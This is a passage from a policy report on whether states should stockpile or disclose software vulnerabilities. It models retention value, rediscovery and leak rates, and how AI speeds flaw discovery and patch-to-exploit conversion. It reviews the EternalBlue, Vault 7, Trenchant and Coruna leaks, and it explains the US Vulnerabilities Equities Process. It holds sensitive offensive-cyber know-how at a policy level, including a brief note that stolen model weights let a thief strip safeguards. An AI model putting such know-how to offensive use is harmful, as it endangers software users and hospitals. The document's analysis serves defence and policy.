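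Neither study can show how often a rival state finds the same flaw, because a foreign intelligence service that finds one has no reason to publish it. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article on the US procedure for these decisions, points out that RAND's figure could overstate this rate, since agencies with different targets may search different software. It could also be too low if rivals want access to the same products and have equally skilled staff. The NSA tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers provide a little direct evidence. Herr and colleagues note that other attackers already had one of the five serious flaws in the leak, or 20 percent, but they warn against trusting that figure because nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stock the five represent.

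Clary nevertheless concludes that the United States may be stockpiling about the right amount, because low rediscovery makes prompt disclosure less valuable. His argument relies on the 5.7 percent rediscovery rate, and he acknowledges that RAND's data leave out theft. In the formula, h includes theft as well as rediscovery. With b/L at 6.7 percent and rediscovery at 5.7 percent, a leak rate of 1 percent a year is enough to eliminate the margin.

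### Waiting for the right moment to use a flaw

The formula treats the benefit as steady over time, which suits long-running espionage. Sabotage brings its benefit at one moment, and using the exploit may reveal it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when a state should use an exploit. The model defines Persistence, P, as the chance that the exploit will still work next year if the state does not use it, and Stealth, S, as the chance that it will still work if the state does. The stakes vary from year to year, and the state knows only the current stakes and how often each level occurs. Its best policy is to set a threshold T and use the exploit whenever the stakes reach it.

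If G(T) is the average gain on the occasions when the state acts, q is the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year, and w is the present value of a dollar next year, then the resource is worth

R = qG(T)/[(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate when to use a vulnerability with a die roll from 1 to 6 that sets the stakes each year. Suppose the discount factor is w = 0.9, an unused vulnerability has a probability P = 0.8 of surviving to the next year, and a used one has a probability S = 0.4. A state that acts on a roll of 3 or more acts two-thirds of the time and gains 4.5 on average when it does, so the vulnerability's expected value is R = 3/(0.28 + 0.24) = 5.77. Acting every year yields 5.47, and waiting for a 6 yields only 2.94. The best threshold is 3. If the payoffs are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, so that rare high-stakes years matter much more, the best threshold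 rises to a roll of 4.

High Persistence favors saving a resource for an important occasion, because it will probably still work next year, while high Stealth favors using it often, because it will probably survive being used. If Stealth is half of Persistence, a resource that never decays while unused is worth 7.69, and the state should wait for a roll of at least 4 before using it. At a Persistence of 0.5, the state should act on almost any roll, and the value drops to 4.52. Faster rediscovery therefore reduces the value of a stockpile and gives its owner a reason to use exploits sooner and for lesser aims.

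Axelrod and Iliev assumed that Persistence was often close to 1, citing evidence that others had rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of Chrome and Firefox flaws over three years. The later Harvard counts for those browsers were higher, at 10.8 and 14.0 percent, which suggests there is less reason to wait before using a flaw. A yearly discovery rate of 14.5 percent and a 10 percent rate of unrelated fixes give a Persistence of about 0.78, close to the worked case above.

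Axelrod and Iliev's main historical example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It relied on four zero-days, and losing one could have disabled part of it. If each flaw had an 86.5 percent chance of staying secret for a year, as RAND's average lifetime implies, the chance that all four would stay secret was only 56 percent. The worm also went undetected for 17 months. Low Persistence, good Stealth and high stakes all favor early use, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that their model fits the case. The fit is weak evidence, since they judged the worm's qualities after they knew how the attack had gone. A University of Kent blog post objected that the model requires guesses at probabilities and a measurement of an attack's effect that nobody can really make.

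The model also leaves out the harm to the state's own population while the flaw stays open. The value R is always positive, so disclosure is never the better choice under the model. To use it to decide whether to disclose the flaw, a state would have to subtract the expected yearly loss hL and account for h rising after each use, because a target that catches an exploit can study and copy it.

### Whether disclosure makes software safer

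The usual case for disclosure is that fixing a flaw leaves attackers with one fewer to find. The computer security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned this long before the rediscovery studies, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). Rescorla argued that a flaw kept secret by a well-meaning finder causes no break-ins until attackers find it themselves or someone discloses it. Disclosing the flaw is meant to prevent attackers from finding it first, which may never happen. The gain must therefore come from making the software measurably safer. Rescorla looked for such an improvement in records of reported flaws and could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given program stays constant for long periods. If fixing flaws does not make new ones harder to find, there is little reason to expect fewer break-ins.

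This is a failure to detect an improvement, which is weaker than evidence that there was none. People also search more intensively over time, which could keep the number of discoveries steady even as the supply of flaws shrinks. Studies of rediscovery partly rebut his argument. In a 2005 reply described by Herr and colleagues, Andy Ozment found that Microsoft had credited more than one discoverer for just under 8 percent of the flaws in its bulletins from 2002 to 2004. If discoveries overlap that much even in a short window, the chance that an attacker will find a given flaw is not negligible.

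Rescorla's doubt depends on Geer's question of how dense flaws are, which also affects how to interpret L. If flaws are dense, attackers can replace a lost one, so disclosure prevents only the extra damage this particular flaw would have allowed. The benefit b also shrinks, because the state can replace the flaw too. D shrinks less, since a published patch leads every attacker to the same flaw with almost no effort. Dense flaws weaken the case for both secrecy and disclosure, and the harm of the patch gap becomes a larger part of the decision. Ablon and Bogart similarly note that their low overlap may mean either that flaws are so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one or that flaws are very hard to find, and either explanation could support retention.

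Rescorla compared disclosure with silence for researchers who found a flaw and did nothing with it. A state that keeps a flaw secret usually intends to use it, and each use gives the target a chance to discover it. His comparison therefore makes secrecy look better than it would be for a state.

### How AI raises the chance of rediscovery

When rivals can run similar models on the same programs, each is more likely to find what the others have found. Since open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in AISI's tests, a state that finds a flaw with a leading model should expect many others to have a comparable tool within a year. So h would rise over time, although the formula treats it as constant. If h is 5 percent for six months and then rises to 15 percent, the state in the invented example would earn a net $0.5 million a year during the first six months and lose $2.5 million a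 year after that. If disclosure did no harm, the state would do best to keep the flaw for six months and then report it.

Current evidence on rediscovery by AI is indirect. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers flaws disclosed and exploited through August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Half of the flaws that Google judged likely to be AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at critical systems. Intelligence agencies are interested in the same kinds of flaws and systems, so h may be rising faster for a state's stockpile than for software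 flaws in general.

Attackers are also searching for vulnerabilities. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to attack many victims at once, but their mistakes probably spoiled the attempt, and the maker has since patched the flaw. Google inferred the use of AI partly from the code, which contained a severity score that the model had made up. A more careful group would leave fewer signs, so one reported case is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

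The rise in h may be smaller where rivals use different models. When Unit 42 compared several models on the same programs, each model missed most of what the others found. No public study has measured how often two states running different models against the same program find the same flaw. Measuring this would inform a retention decision much better than the 2017 figures do, and it would be fairly cheap.

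AI also lowers b, because flaws can be found on demand, and raises d, because software makers find more of their own flaws. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), an executive at Google Cloud, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers use AI models that find vulnerabilities in their daily work, with a dangerous transition before that. If d in the example rose from 10 to 50 percent a year, a flaw with an h of 5.7 percent would be worth $0.5 million instead of $1.4 million, so a state would have less to gain from secrecy even if rivals found nothing.

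### How AI makes disclosure more dangerous

Faster exploit writing has the opposite effect, because it increases D. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) lists three conditions under which disclosure protects users: attackers don't already know the flaw, the maker can patch it before attackers find it, and users have time to install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. The paper argues that AI is weakening all three, and that turning a patch into an exploit now takes hours instead of days or weeks.

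A simple calculation shows how strongly this affects D. Landolt and colleagues assume that the protected share of users grows at a steady rate once a patch is out. Suppose that everyone is protected after n days, that attackers have a working exploit after a days, and that attacks cost c dollars a day when nobody is protected. Adding up the damage from day a to day n gives

D = c(n − a)²/(2n).

With invented values of $0.5 million for c and 60 days for n, an exploit that takes 30 days to build leads to $3.75 million of damage. One that takes a single day leads to $14.5 million. Combining these figures with the earlier example gives the following decisions:

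| Yearly rate at which others get the flaw (h) | Value of keeping it (V) | Exploit takes 30 days (D = $3.75m) | Exploit takes 1 day (D = $14.5m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | +$1.4m | Retain | Retain |
| 15% | −$8.3m | Disclose | Retain |
| 30% | −$15.6m | Disclose | Disclose |

In the middle row, faster exploit writing alone changes the decision to secrecy. If AI also doubles h, the decision changes back to disclosure. Because AI affects both numbers, nobody can tell from AI progress alone whether states should keep more flaws secret or fewer.

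Data from 2026 suggest a rise in D. Mascellino reports that Google counted 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August, up from an average of 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days accounted for 11 of the 18, compared with 8 a year earlier. The other flaws were already public when attackers exploited them. Their number rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, which accounts for most of the growth, and Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to analyze patches. In one case, an AI agent from the security company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were exploiting it within a week.

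The evidence that each flaw has become more dangerous is weaker. Disclosures doubled during the same eight months, so part of the rise in attacks may reflect the larger number of public flaws. Zero-day attacks jumped to 22 in August, which may be the start of a trend or one unusual month. These counts include only detected attacks, so they may miss flaws that a careful intelligence service exploited.

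VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 are more reassuring. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI discovery, or 1.3 percent, the same share as for all flaws disclosed in that period. The comparison does not measure whether attackers exploited the AI-discovered flaws faster. With only 14 cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 2.2 percent. The leading AI search programs also started only in April and May, so the figures mostly describe the time before them.

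VulnCheck found that the average time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The tracker that IAPS cites gave 20 hours for April. These averages differ by a factor of almost 100, probably because the trackers select different flaws and use different starting points. Their counts of exploited flaws also differ, with 495 in VulnCheck's list for six months and about 140 in Google's for eight. The trackers show the same downward trend in time to exploitation, but neither average is a safe value for a in the calculation above.

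The 1.3 percent figure also affects D. If attackers exploit only about one disclosed flaw in 75, the expected harm from disclosing an ordinary flaw is small, about $190,000 (1.3 percent of the $14.5 million above). But a flaw that an intelligence agency has chosen to keep is far more likely than average to attract attackers, because agencies keep flaws that make good exploits. The right probability for such a flaw lies somewhere between 1.3 percent and certainty, and no public data narrow that range much.

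A state can also reduce D directly. In the last calculation, suppose users finish installing the patch in 14 days instead of 60, and attackers still need only one day to write an exploit. The damage falls from $14.5 million to about $3 million, less than when the exploit took a month. At an h of 15 percent, this makes disclosure the better choice again. Funding faster patch installation therefore protects users and makes disclosure a better option for the state.

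## How secret hacking tools have leaked

The decision to retain a flaw also depends on the leak rate, which must be estimated from known cases because RAND's data exclude theft. Four cases have a useful public record: an NSA exploit called EternalBlue, the CIA tools called Vault 7, the exploits that a manager at the contractor L3Harris Trenchant sold to a Russian broker, and an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna. The first three came from American agencies or their suppliers, and Coruna probably did too. Other countries may lose tools just as often without the losses becoming public.

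### EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in an old Windows protocol for sharing files over a network, and let an attacker run code on a remote machine. The NSA kept it secret for five years, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). In *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, Schneier cites a former NSA employee who called the quality of the intelligence it produced "unreal".

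In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Reuters (2016) reported that US investigators were focusing on a theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. That theory concerned the first batch of tools, which worked against network equipment from companies such as Cisco, and may not explain how the group got EternalBlue.

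Schneier writes that the NSA alerted Microsoft when the agency realized the Shadow Brokers had stolen the EternalBlue exploit, but he does not say when that was. Microsoft issued a patch on March 14, 2017, seven months after the first tools appeared online. The group published EternalBlue on April 14, so users who had been exposed for five years had a month to install the patch.

On May 12 criminals released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, locked the files on each computer and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and other services. Officials counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true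 total at about 19,500. The NHS received no reports of harm to patients and had not calculated the cost when the report came out. The damage could have been much greater if a researcher had not found a way to switch off the locking that same evening. Steinberg and colleagues put the worldwide loss at about $4 billion, without explaining where the figure comes from.

NotPetya followed on June 27. It combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a freely available tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. Russian military intelligence planted NotPetya in an update to a tax program that about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used, and it spread from there to multinational companies. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The US and British governments publicly blamed Russia the next February (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack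 in History'*).

A White House assessment put the damage from the NotPetya attack at $10 billion. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study by Federal Reserve economists, offers a partial check on that figure. It lists the costs that eight large companies reported, from $15 million at the advertising firm WPP to $670 million at the drug maker Merck, which add up to $1.8 billion. It also compares the profits of the companies' customers with those of similar firms and estimates that the customers lost a further $7.3 billion. This total of $9.1 billion is close to the White House figure, but the two cover different victims. The study leaves out Ukrainian firms, government agencies and hospitals, so the full loss may have been well above $10 billion.

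In the retention formula, L includes only losses on the state's own side. Four of the eight companies (Merck, FedEx, Mondelez and Nuance) are American, and they reported $1.34 billion in losses. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing that much has an expected cost of $13.4 million a year, and the NSA could reasonably have valued its access at more than that. The figure omits losses to the companies' American customers and to everyone abroad. A US agency that weighed only American losses would have ignored those of Danish shipping and English hospitals.

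### How far slow patching was to blame

The best argument against blaming the NSA alone for WannaCry is that Microsoft had released the patch 59 days before the attack. Every infected NHS organization was running Windows that was either unpatched or too old to receive a patch. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available, and the health service's technology agency had sent alerts on March 17 and April 28. Properly configured firewalls could also have kept the worm out.

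In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, published days after the attack, Microsoft accepted that customers had to install updates. It also compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military and called for governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them.

The damage from WannaCry cannot be divided between retention and slow patching, because the attack needed both. Users would have had years to install the fix if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, and the leaked exploit would have worked on few computers if users had installed the fix within two months. An earlier attack was due to retention alone. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an espionage group of that name that was using a variant of an NSA tool against targets in Hong Kong and Belgium in March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers released the original. Buckeye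 got in partly through a Windows flaw that two other leaked NSA exploits also used. Its victims could not have fixed the flaw, because no patch existed until March 2017, but the NSA could have had it fixed earlier.

| Attack | Patch available | Would prompt patching have prevented it? | Would early disclosure have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckeye, from March 2016 | No | No | Probably |
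| WannaCry, May 2017 | For 59 days | Yes, on supported versions of Windows | Mostly |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | For 105 days | Partly | Partly |

Earlier disclosure and faster patching would have been less effective against NotPetya because it did not depend on EternalBlue alone. It could enter one unpatched computer, collect passwords there with Mimikatz, and use them to log in to patched computers on the same network. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its staff had planned and budgeted for a redesign of the network's security, but the company never carried it out, and neither an earlier report from the NSA nor faster patching would have fully made up for that.

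Early disclosure would also have left some systems unpatched for a time, but attackers would have had to build an exploit themselves, whereas the Shadow Brokers gave them a finished tool.

The English data also show that a month or two of warning achieves little. By the evening of May 14, 61 days after the patch and two days into the emergency, 44 percent of family doctors' practices had installed the fixes. At a steady pace of installation, about 43 percent would have been protected when WannaCry arrived, but the true share was probably lower because the attack prompted many practices to act. The NSA's warning therefore cut the number of exposed practices by less than half.

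### Vault 7

The CIA learned of its largest data loss on March 7, 2017, when WikiLeaks, a publisher of leaked documents, announced that it had hacking tools from the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee had taken them in spring 2016. The task force could only estimate the size of the theft at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because the center's development network did not monitor user activity. Staff also shared administrator passwords, and the center had no effective controls on removable drives.

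The CIA did not know about the theft for a year, so it could not warn software makers during that time. When it found out, it was unprepared because the center had never planned how to limit the harm if its tools became public. The task force blamed a culture that put building cyber weapons ahead of securing them. This culture favored offense over defense even on the center's own network.

WikiLeaks later described 35 tools and released some source code. The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, which the center had protected better. This probably limited the damage, and there is no widely cited estimate of the cost to outsiders like those for EternalBlue. The case matters more as evidence of how often tools leak. The task force wrote that if a hostile state had taken the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of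 the loss". The number of known leaks is therefore a minimum, since it includes only thefts that somebody revealed or detected.

### The Trenchant sales

The Trenchant case has the strongest link to a government supplier, because the thief admitted the theft in court. Peter Williams, an Australian who once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was general manager of Trenchant, the defense company L3Harris's exploit development unit. He pleaded guilty on October 29, 2025, to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him in February 2026 to 87 months in prison.

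According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams stole eight exploit components over three years. Trenchant had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. The broker who bought them advertises to customers that include the Russian government. Under its written contracts with Williams, the broker would pay him at the sale and make further payments for support, much as government buyers pay in stages. The sales were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and the court ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million.

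Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, about 27 times the amount he forfeited. That figure covers only the company's commercial loss, and the harm to people whose devices the broker's customers may have broken into is unknown. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices, but they did not identify the exploits, and the Justice Department's announcement does not mention any warning to software makers. If nobody warned them, the flaws may have stayed unpatched after the US government knew that a Russian broker had the exploits.

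### Coruna

Coruna is a set of 23 exploits, arranged in five complete chains, that could take over iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three users in 2025. In February, Google captured parts of it being used by a customer of an unnamed surveillance company. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was running it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

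The sources differ in how firmly they tie the kit to the US government:

- Google names no government supplier. It notes that the developers' comments are in native English, and it says that the route between the three users is unclear.
- Rocky Cole, a cofounder of the phone security company iVerify, told *Wired* that the tools were "very likely" American, judging by features that the code shares with modules others have attributed to the US government.
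- Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna, at least in part.
- Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, summarizes TechCrunch as reporting that the kit is "definitely" of US origin, which is stronger than "at least in part" from two unnamed people.

Coruna's American origin is likely but unproven, and the evidence linking the kit to Williams is weaker. He worked at Trenchant and was stealing exploits in the right years, but he admitted to stealing only eight components, and the kit contains 23. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch*, a commentary on the TechCrunch report, also notes that nobody has established how Coruna leaked.

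Most of the damage that Google saw in 2025 was to people with outdated software. By January 2024, more than a year before Google first captured the kit, Apple had fixed all the flaws that let it into a phone. Whoever owned the exploits may have used some of them earlier, when no patch existed. Google also warns that several groups now have the kit's advanced techniques and can combine them with newly found flaws. Some comments in the criminals' own code read as if an AI model had written them, so less skilled groups may already be using AI to adapt what they acquire.

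### Estimating the leak rate

Three confirmed thefts of hacking tools from American agencies or their suppliers came to light between 2016 and 2025: the Shadow Brokers, Vault 7 and Trenchant cases. That is 0.3 a year, but with so few events, the count is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from 0.06 to 0.9 a year.

The formula uses the chance that a particular flaw leaks, which also depends on how much of the stockpile each theft exposes. That share is a guess, because the size of the stockpile is secret. If the average theft exposes a tenth of the flaws the United States retains, the leak rate is 3 percent a year. If it exposes a thirtieth, the rate is 1 percent, which is still enough to reverse the decision in the invented example.

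The rate may look higher than it would over a longer period because the count starts in 2016, when the first of these leaks became public, but leaving out thefts that nobody noticed makes it look lower. The estimate also omits cases where an agency exposes a tool by using it. Symantec thinks Buckeye, for example, may have rebuilt the NSA tool from network traffic it had recorded during an NSA attack.

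The leak rate should also rise with the number of organizations that hold a copy. If each holder has a 2 percent chance a year of losing an exploit, the rate is 2 percent for an exploit that one agency developed and kept, and about 11 percent for one that a contractor has sold to five governments, since the contractor also holds a copy. Buying exploits is therefore riskier than developing them, unless the seller's security is much better than the buyer's.

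Thefts also expose many flaws at once. In most years nothing leaks, and then dozens of flaws may need patches in the same month, a pattern that an average yearly rate hides. An owner can warn every affected software maker on the day it discovers a theft if it has prepared the warnings in advance, which the CIA had not done.

### When the secret is a model

Patching a flaw makes a leaked exploit for it useless, but someone who steals a capable AI model can use it to keep finding flaws, including ones the model's owner has never seen and so cannot report.

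The harm from AI theft depends on what the thief gets. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it indefinitely and remove its safeguards. Someone who steals a customer's login can use the model only until the developer closes the account. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Buckeye may have copied hacking tools in a similar way, by observing them in use.

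The exploit cases are only a loose guide to how often models will leak, but they suggest that the danger comes from insiders, since the thieves at the CIA and Trenchant had legitimate access. The weights of a leading model probably fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so copying them should be easier to notice than copying eight exploits, although the CIA failed to notice the loss of at least 180 gigabytes.

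States can affect this risk by how they buy access to a model. If an agency uses the model on the developer's computers, it never holds the weights, just as the customer of a hosted spying service never sees the exploit. But the developer may be able to see what the agency is attacking. An agency that wants to hide its targets would prefer a copy on its own classified network, which creates another place where the weights can be stolen. The CIA's tools leaked from a classified development network whose users the agency was not monitoring.

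If open-weight models catch up within four to seven months, as AISI found, a stolen model gives a thief an advantage for only about half a year, which limits the damage. Even so, suppose the model lets its new owner produce ten exploits a month that public models could not. That would make 60 in six months, compared with the eight components that Williams sold over three years.

The owner of a stolen AI model could run the same model on its own side's most important software and report the flaws it finds before the thief can use them. This would be the nearest equivalent to the NSA's warning to Microsoft. Reporting the flaws helps only if someone can fix them in time, which open-source maintainers have struggled to do with the flaws Anthropic has reported.

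## How governments decide to keep or disclose a vulnerability

The United States government decides whether to keep or report a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which agencies that break into foreign networks and agencies that protect American ones review each flaw together. "Equities" are the interests an agency has at stake. The process began in February 2010 and stayed secret for years. Its rules have been public since November 2017, when the White House released a charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). In a law review article, *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*, Gaudion (2024) points out that the VEP is only executive branch policy and that no American or international law expressly forbids a government from keeping a flaw. A president can therefore rewrite the rules without asking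 Congress.

### One flaw through the American process

If an NSA analyst had found the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw before Mythos Preview did, the NSA would have had to submit it, because the charter covers flaws that an agency newly discovers and that the public does not know about. "Newly" means after February 16, 2010, though agencies may submit older flaws too. The charter excludes weaknesses caused by careless configuration and devices designed without any security. The submission describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends either disclosure or "restriction", the charter's term for keeping the flaw secret.

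| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the flaw with a recommendation | The agency that found it | As soon as practicable |
| Notify the other agencies | The NSA | One business day |
| Claim an interest, and agree or object | The other agencies | Five business days |
| Try to settle any objection | The agencies that disagree | Seven business days |
| Decide disputed cases | The Equities Review Board | Monthly meeting, or sooner |
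| Report the flaw to its maker | Usually the agency that found it | Seven business days, if possible |
| Reconsider a retained flaw | The Equities Review Board | Every year |

Telling a vendor about a disputed flaw could take about eight weeks, counting 20 business days of procedure and a wait of up to a month for the board to meet.

As the secretariat, the NSA receives submissions, circulates them and keeps the records. It is also one of the main finders of flaws, so in this case it would submit the FreeBSD flaw to itself. A member of the White House's National Security Council staff directs the process.

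Ten bodies sit on the board: the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the White House budget office. Defense's representation includes the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, and Justice's includes the FBI. About four of the ten have a direct interest in using flaws. The Department of Health and Human Services has no permanent seat, although WannaCry showed how badly a leaked exploit can hurt hospitals. Other agencies may join when a flaw concerns them.

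An annex to the charter lists questions for members to consider. The defensive ones cover how widely people use the product, what access an attacker would need, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to discover it, and whether users would install a patch. Most of these would favor disclosing the FreeBSD flaw, since it gave anyone on the internet full control of an exposed server. The likelihood of discovery would have been harder to judge. In 2025 a reviewer could have taken 17 years without a discovery as good evidence that nobody would find the flaw, but in 2026 Mythos Preview found it after a single request.

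On the other side, members consider what intelligence the flaw could yield, whether another method would work as well, and whether disclosure would expose sources or past operations. They also consider possible damage to relations with companies and allies. The charter does not weight these factors. It generally favors disclosure unless the government has an "overriding interest" in using the flaw, and officials decide case by case what is overriding.

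The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it cannot. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council. Between full secrecy and full disclosure, the board can limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or send out protective advice without describing the flaw. In the FreeBSD case, it could have advised server owners to block outside access to the file-sharing service. This would have protected some of them but might also have led attackers to examine the service.

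### Flaws the board never decides on

Under the charter, an agreement with a private seller or a foreign partner can limit the government's freedom to disclose a flaw. Exploit sellers have reason to insist on such terms, since disclosure would destroy a product they may still be selling to others. If a seller's contract forbids disclosure, the board has little left to decide. The FBI's 2016 purchase of a method for unlocking an iPhone fell outside the process for a different reason. The bureau had not bought the technical details, so it had nothing to submit.

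The exemption gives agencies a reason to buy flaws rather than search for them. If an agency's own analysts find the FreeBSD flaw, nine other bodies can argue for disclosing it, but an agency that buys the flaw under a nondisclosure agreement can cite the contract to avoid that review. Nobody outside the government knows how many flaws agencies acquire this way. Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, both former White House cybersecurity officials, proposed in 2016 that the government stop signing such agreements. Sellers might then raise their prices or refuse to deal with American agencies.

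AI could make the exemption less important. An agency that searches for flaws with a model it operates has no seller to protect, so everything it finds falls under the charter. But agencies can also pay a contractor to run the model and deliver only access to the target, leaving them, like the FBI, without the details of the flaw.

### What the public counts reveal

The NSA stated in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws in products made or used in the United States that went through its internal review. The rest included some that the makers had fixed before the agency told them. Officials told Reuters that year that the NSA often used a flaw in its own operations before reporting it, so a high disclosure rate does not rule out long delays.

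In 2016 Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated that the US government held dozens of zero-days, not the hundreds or thousands that many people assumed, and that it added fewer than ten a year. IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now* reports that Michael Daniel, then President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, also maintained that the stockpile was smaller than people imagined. Healey had to rely on official statements, leaks and interviews, and Daniel was defending a process he directed.

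Official figures came much later. The charter requires a yearly report with at least an unclassified summary, but the government had published none when the think tank Third Way criticized the omission in *To Patch or Not to Patch*. A 2019 law required the government to report some numbers. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 had since been patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that the government did not reveal how many it kept.

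The 2023 figures still allow a rough check on the older claims. Ten flaws left the stockpile that year after the government reconsidered them. If the stockpile did not shrink, the government must have kept at least ten new ones. It disclosed 29 others at first review, so on that assumption it disclosed at most 74 percent of the 39 or more new flaws it reviewed. The NSA's 91 percent could still be right if it included flaws the agency reported after using them for a few years. Healey's estimate of fewer than ten additions a year fits less well. If it was right, then the stockpile was shrinking, 2023 was an unusual year, or agencies had started keeping more flaws than in 2016.

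None of this shows how many flaws sellers' contracts protect, or how many flaws agencies should have submitted but did not. The government has never acknowledged making EternalBlue, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board reviewed the underlying flaw, the most damaging one known to have leaked.

### Nobody but us

American officials have often defended secrecy by arguing that "nobody but us" (NOBUS) can use some flaws. In 2013, former NSA director Michael Hayden gave the *Washington Post* the example of an encryption weakness that takes "four acres of Cray computers" to exploit. If no rival has such computers, he argued, the agency has no legal or ethical duty to get the weakness fixed. When the claim is true, adversaries have almost no chance of exploiting the flaw, so keeping it secret does Americans almost no harm.

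An exclusive advantage can come from computing power, a secret key, access to a particular cable or network, or skill. Even a secret key may not keep the advantage exclusive. In 2006 the US standards agency approved a random number generator called Dual EC, which relied on two fixed values. Anyone who knew the hidden mathematical relation between them could predict the generator's output and decrypt messages that depended on it. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had arranged to know the relation. Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls with a value of its own. In 2015 the company discovered unauthorized changes to its code, and outside researchers showed that an intruder had replaced Juniper's value with another one in 2012. The generator's design made it easy to install a new secret key without learning anyone's existing one.

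AI mainly threatens advantages that depend on skill. A rival needs only a model good enough to find a given flaw, even if better models exist. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, cites a US government evaluation in which the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading closed models by about eight months in cyber tasks. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, which American and British government testers also placed well below the leaders. A researcher has still used it to find new flaws in real software.

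If the lag is eight months, or the four to seven that AISI measured, a flaw that only the best American model can find may stay exclusive for well under a year. The charter's yearly review would then come four to eight months after the advantage had probably ended. The agency would need to recheck such a flaw every few months, or whenever a rival released a stronger model.

An agency could also test the claim by running the best open-weight model on the same program. If the model finds the flaw, the agency can no longer assume that it has exclusive use of it. A failed search is much less informative. If the model misses the flaw in 1,000 runs, the agency can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 0.3 percent per run. At that rate, a rival making 1,000 runs would still find the flaw 95 percent of the time. To be equally confident that such a rival had less than a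 5 percent chance, the agency would need about 58,000 runs without finding the flaw. At $20 a run, roughly what the OpenBSD search by Carlini and colleagues cost, this would cost almost $1.2 million, which is more than a government might pay for a finished exploit.

Unit 42's comparison gives the doctrine some support, since other models found only 21 percent of the flaws that the most productive model found. But that protection weakens as more rivals search. If five rivals each have an independent 21 percent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 69 percent.

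### Who decides and who checks in Britain and Australia

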